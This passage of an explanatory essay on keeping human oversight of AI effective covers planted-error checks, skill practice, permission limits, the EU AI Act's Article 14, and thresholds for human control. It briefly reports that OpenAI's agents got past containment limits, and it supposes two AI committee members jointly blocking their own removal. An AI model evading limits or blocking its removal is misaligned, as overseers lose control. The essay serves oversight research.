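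The benefits office could copy this approach if its software rarely made mistakes. Four planted errors a day would take the official less than five minutes to review at her usual pace, and she would learn immediately whether she had caught them. After 20 working days, the office would have 80 results from which to estimate how often she catches such errors. A manager would have few other ways to tell whether an official who approves nearly everything is careless or has good software.

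This method depends on the planted errors resembling real ones. An official who learns to find altered dates may still miss two people merged into one tax record, an error nobody thought to plant. The office would also have to keep every planted error from reaching a claimant. Baggage screening is evidence that the method can work for visual searches, but reading an AI's drafts requires other kinds of judgement.

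Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve skill as well as attention. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that employers should require office workers to practise this way, as airlines require pilots to. One day of practice a month would take about 5 per cent of an official's working time, and the office would process fewer claims that day.

Research on pilots suggests what officials should practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The office might therefore gain little from having officials type letters by hand. They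 would need to practise working out from the original records whether someone qualifies.

Casner and colleagues did not compare pilots who had practised with pilots who had not, so their study does not show how much practice is enough. Experiments on AI advice offer little help because few follow people for long. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that participants typically took part in a single session.

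### Limits on what the system can do

Safeguards applied to the AI system don't depend on someone staying alert all day. For example, an agent without permission to send money can't send it, even when no one is watching. These safeguards protect particular parts of an informed decision.

| Measure | Condition it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Authority, because the step remains a person's to take | Staff widen the limits to save time, or a capable agent gets around them |
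| A delay before irreversible actions | Time | Nobody uses the delay to check |
| Approval only for consequential steps | Authority and time, for those steps | Someone misjudges which steps are consequential |
| The ability to undo | Real alternatives after the system has acted | Nobody notices the mistake, or its effects have spread |

None of them supplies information or understanding. If the clerk has a day to examine a payment but can't see the invoice, she will probably approve it a day later. She needs measures that help her judge as well as the delay. Deciding first, planted errors and practice are all meant to protect understanding, and practice also preserves a real alternative to the system. A good explanation can supply information, and it improves understanding if the person can check it.

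Where to put a delay depends on who would suffer from a mistake. The benefits office could pay approved claims immediately and hold refusals for two days, because it may recover money it paid by mistake, but a family wrongly refused can lose its home. Who would suffer also matters when judging whether an action can be undone. The office can restore a payment in minutes, but this doesn't restore a tenancy the family has lost in the meantime.

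Asking for approval only on consequential steps gives reviewers more time for each, but nobody sees the mistakes in the other steps. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer has 400 minutes to check them. If the company sends her the 100 riskiest payments, which include 12 of the mistakes, she has four minutes for each and catches 90 per cent of the 12, or about 11. If it sends her 400 payments, which include 18 of the mistakes, she has one minute for each and must catch more than 60 per cent of the 18 to do better.

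She would catch only nine at 50 per cent, but 12 or 13 at 70 per cent, which would make the wider review worth it. The company can't tell which rate applies without knowing how her performance falls as she speeds up, and it can also use planted errors to measure that. It should also give more weight to the mistakes it cannot reverse. If the eight mistakes outside the narrower review are small overpayments to regular suppliers, missing them may be acceptable.

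Michigan's decision to end automatic fraud findings and the five-second halt in futures trading in 2010 give some support to these measures. But neither was a controlled trial, and OpenAI's agents got past limits meant to contain them. Permission limits are most dependable for systems that are not skilled enough to get around them, such as those in Michigan and Australia.

### What Article 14 requires

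The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This would cover the benefits software, because the Act's high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

Under Article 14, a system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

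- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these duties address information, understanding, alternatives and authority, but they address time less fully. An office could give an official a manual, a training course and a stop button, and still assign her 400 claims a day.

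The Act's treatment of automation bias is also fairly weak. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, but awareness is not the same as resistance. In *AI Watchdog*, people resisted more without becoming more aware, and many of the Volvo drivers who crashed had heard that their car would miss some obstacles. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ask whether the law should require awareness alone or regulate the risk of bias directly. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should draw on research into how people use AI.

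The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. But neither has to reach a judgement before seeing the system's result. If both tend to accept its matches, the second check will add less protection than it seems to.

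Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* that many terms in the draft EU AI Act were too vague. For example, the draft required developers to provide information about a system's accuracy and limitations but didn't say how detailed it had to be. They argued that regulators can't tell whether oversight is effective without a sound theory of how people work with AI. The vagueness was deliberate, since detailed rules would soon be out of date, but it leaves much of the detail to the people who write the standards.

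Nobody will be able to judge the results for some time, because an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not cover military systems, so it does nothing about the nuclear scenarios.

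The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators don't accept a token review as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

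Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. A government can then adopt a flawed system and claim that the public is safe because a person supervises it. When the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person.

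Michigan's experience partly supports him, because staff took some part in many of the wrong fraud findings. If the law had required only that a person take part, many of those findings would have been lawful, and the faulty averaging could have continued.

Green proposes that institutions do most of the overseeing. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This focuses oversight on the decision to buy the software, over which the benefits official has no influence.

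One reply is that the AI Act also sets requirements for a high-risk system's data, accuracy, testing and documentation, so a company can't meet its obligations just by assigning a person to oversee a bad product. Another reply is to plan for unreliable overseers. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux proposes borrowing safeguards from democracies, which limit officials' terms, divide decisions among several people and let courts review them because they expect officials to fail sometimes.

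Green's evidence also concerns oversight as governments usually arrange it, and better arrangements might work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that effective overseers need enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power and access to the facts largely match the five conditions of an informed decision, but those conditions leave out intentions. If the office pays its official by the number of claims she closes, she may meet all five and still not look for errors. Self-control also matters, since an exhausted person may know what she ought to check and still not check it.

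This account suggests what Green's proposed review could examine. An agency that claims effective oversight could show how often its overseers find planted errors, how long they have for each case and what happens to them when they disagree with the software. Green's objection still applies to an agency that can't show this.

### Measuring how much control people have left

A law can also set a minimum for human involvement. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider thresholds for how many people decisive coalitions must include in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of those coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

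A threshold has to account for the power to block as well as the power to decide. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to act, and two members are AI systems. The AI systems can't decide anything by themselves, but the three people need at least one of their votes, so the two AI systems can jointly block any change, including their own removal. A rule that people must hold most of the seats would allow this.

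Like the coalition counts, such thresholds do not measure whether the benefits official understands the drafts. The reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux propose is more relevant to her problem, because an organisation can restore human decision-making only if it has kept the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

The office could test this by switching the software off for a day. Suppose ten officials together normally approve 4,000 drafts a day, but each can assess only 40 claims by hand. They would finish 400, and the office would learn that it needs 90 more trained people to keep up. It might reasonably decide to keep only enough trained people for urgent cases. Reviewing the 400 decisions would also show whether the officials could still assess claims correctly. The test would give them practice too, although some claimants would wait longer.

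In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for understanding instead of participation. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. The person must be able to check more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to refer a case to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another.

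This does not require her to do the whole job by hand. A programmer must understand what the code has to guarantee and how it could fail, but needn't remember every command. Lin and colleagues suggest testing people without AI help, for example by asking programmers to diagnose planted bugs or doctors to review charts with deliberate errors. If people fall below the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, change the person's role or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it. Officials would then no longer take the blame for drafts they can't judge.

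They also recognise that such checks can become a formality. If an employer rewards speed, staff will give the shortest answer that lets them continue. A more fundamental problem is that Lin and colleagues offer no data to support their claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, or to show where that threshold lies. If understanding and the ability to intervene decline together gradually, any pass mark will be partly arbitrary, though it could still be useful, as it is in a driving test.

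Researchers have tried some parts of the proposed safeguards. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, for instance, measured how many hidden mistakes programmers could find, although the programmers still had the agent's help. The proposals themselves are at an earlier stage. Lin and colleagues report no trial of their threshold, and Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was still developing its agency audits, which would let governments, companies and researchers assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.
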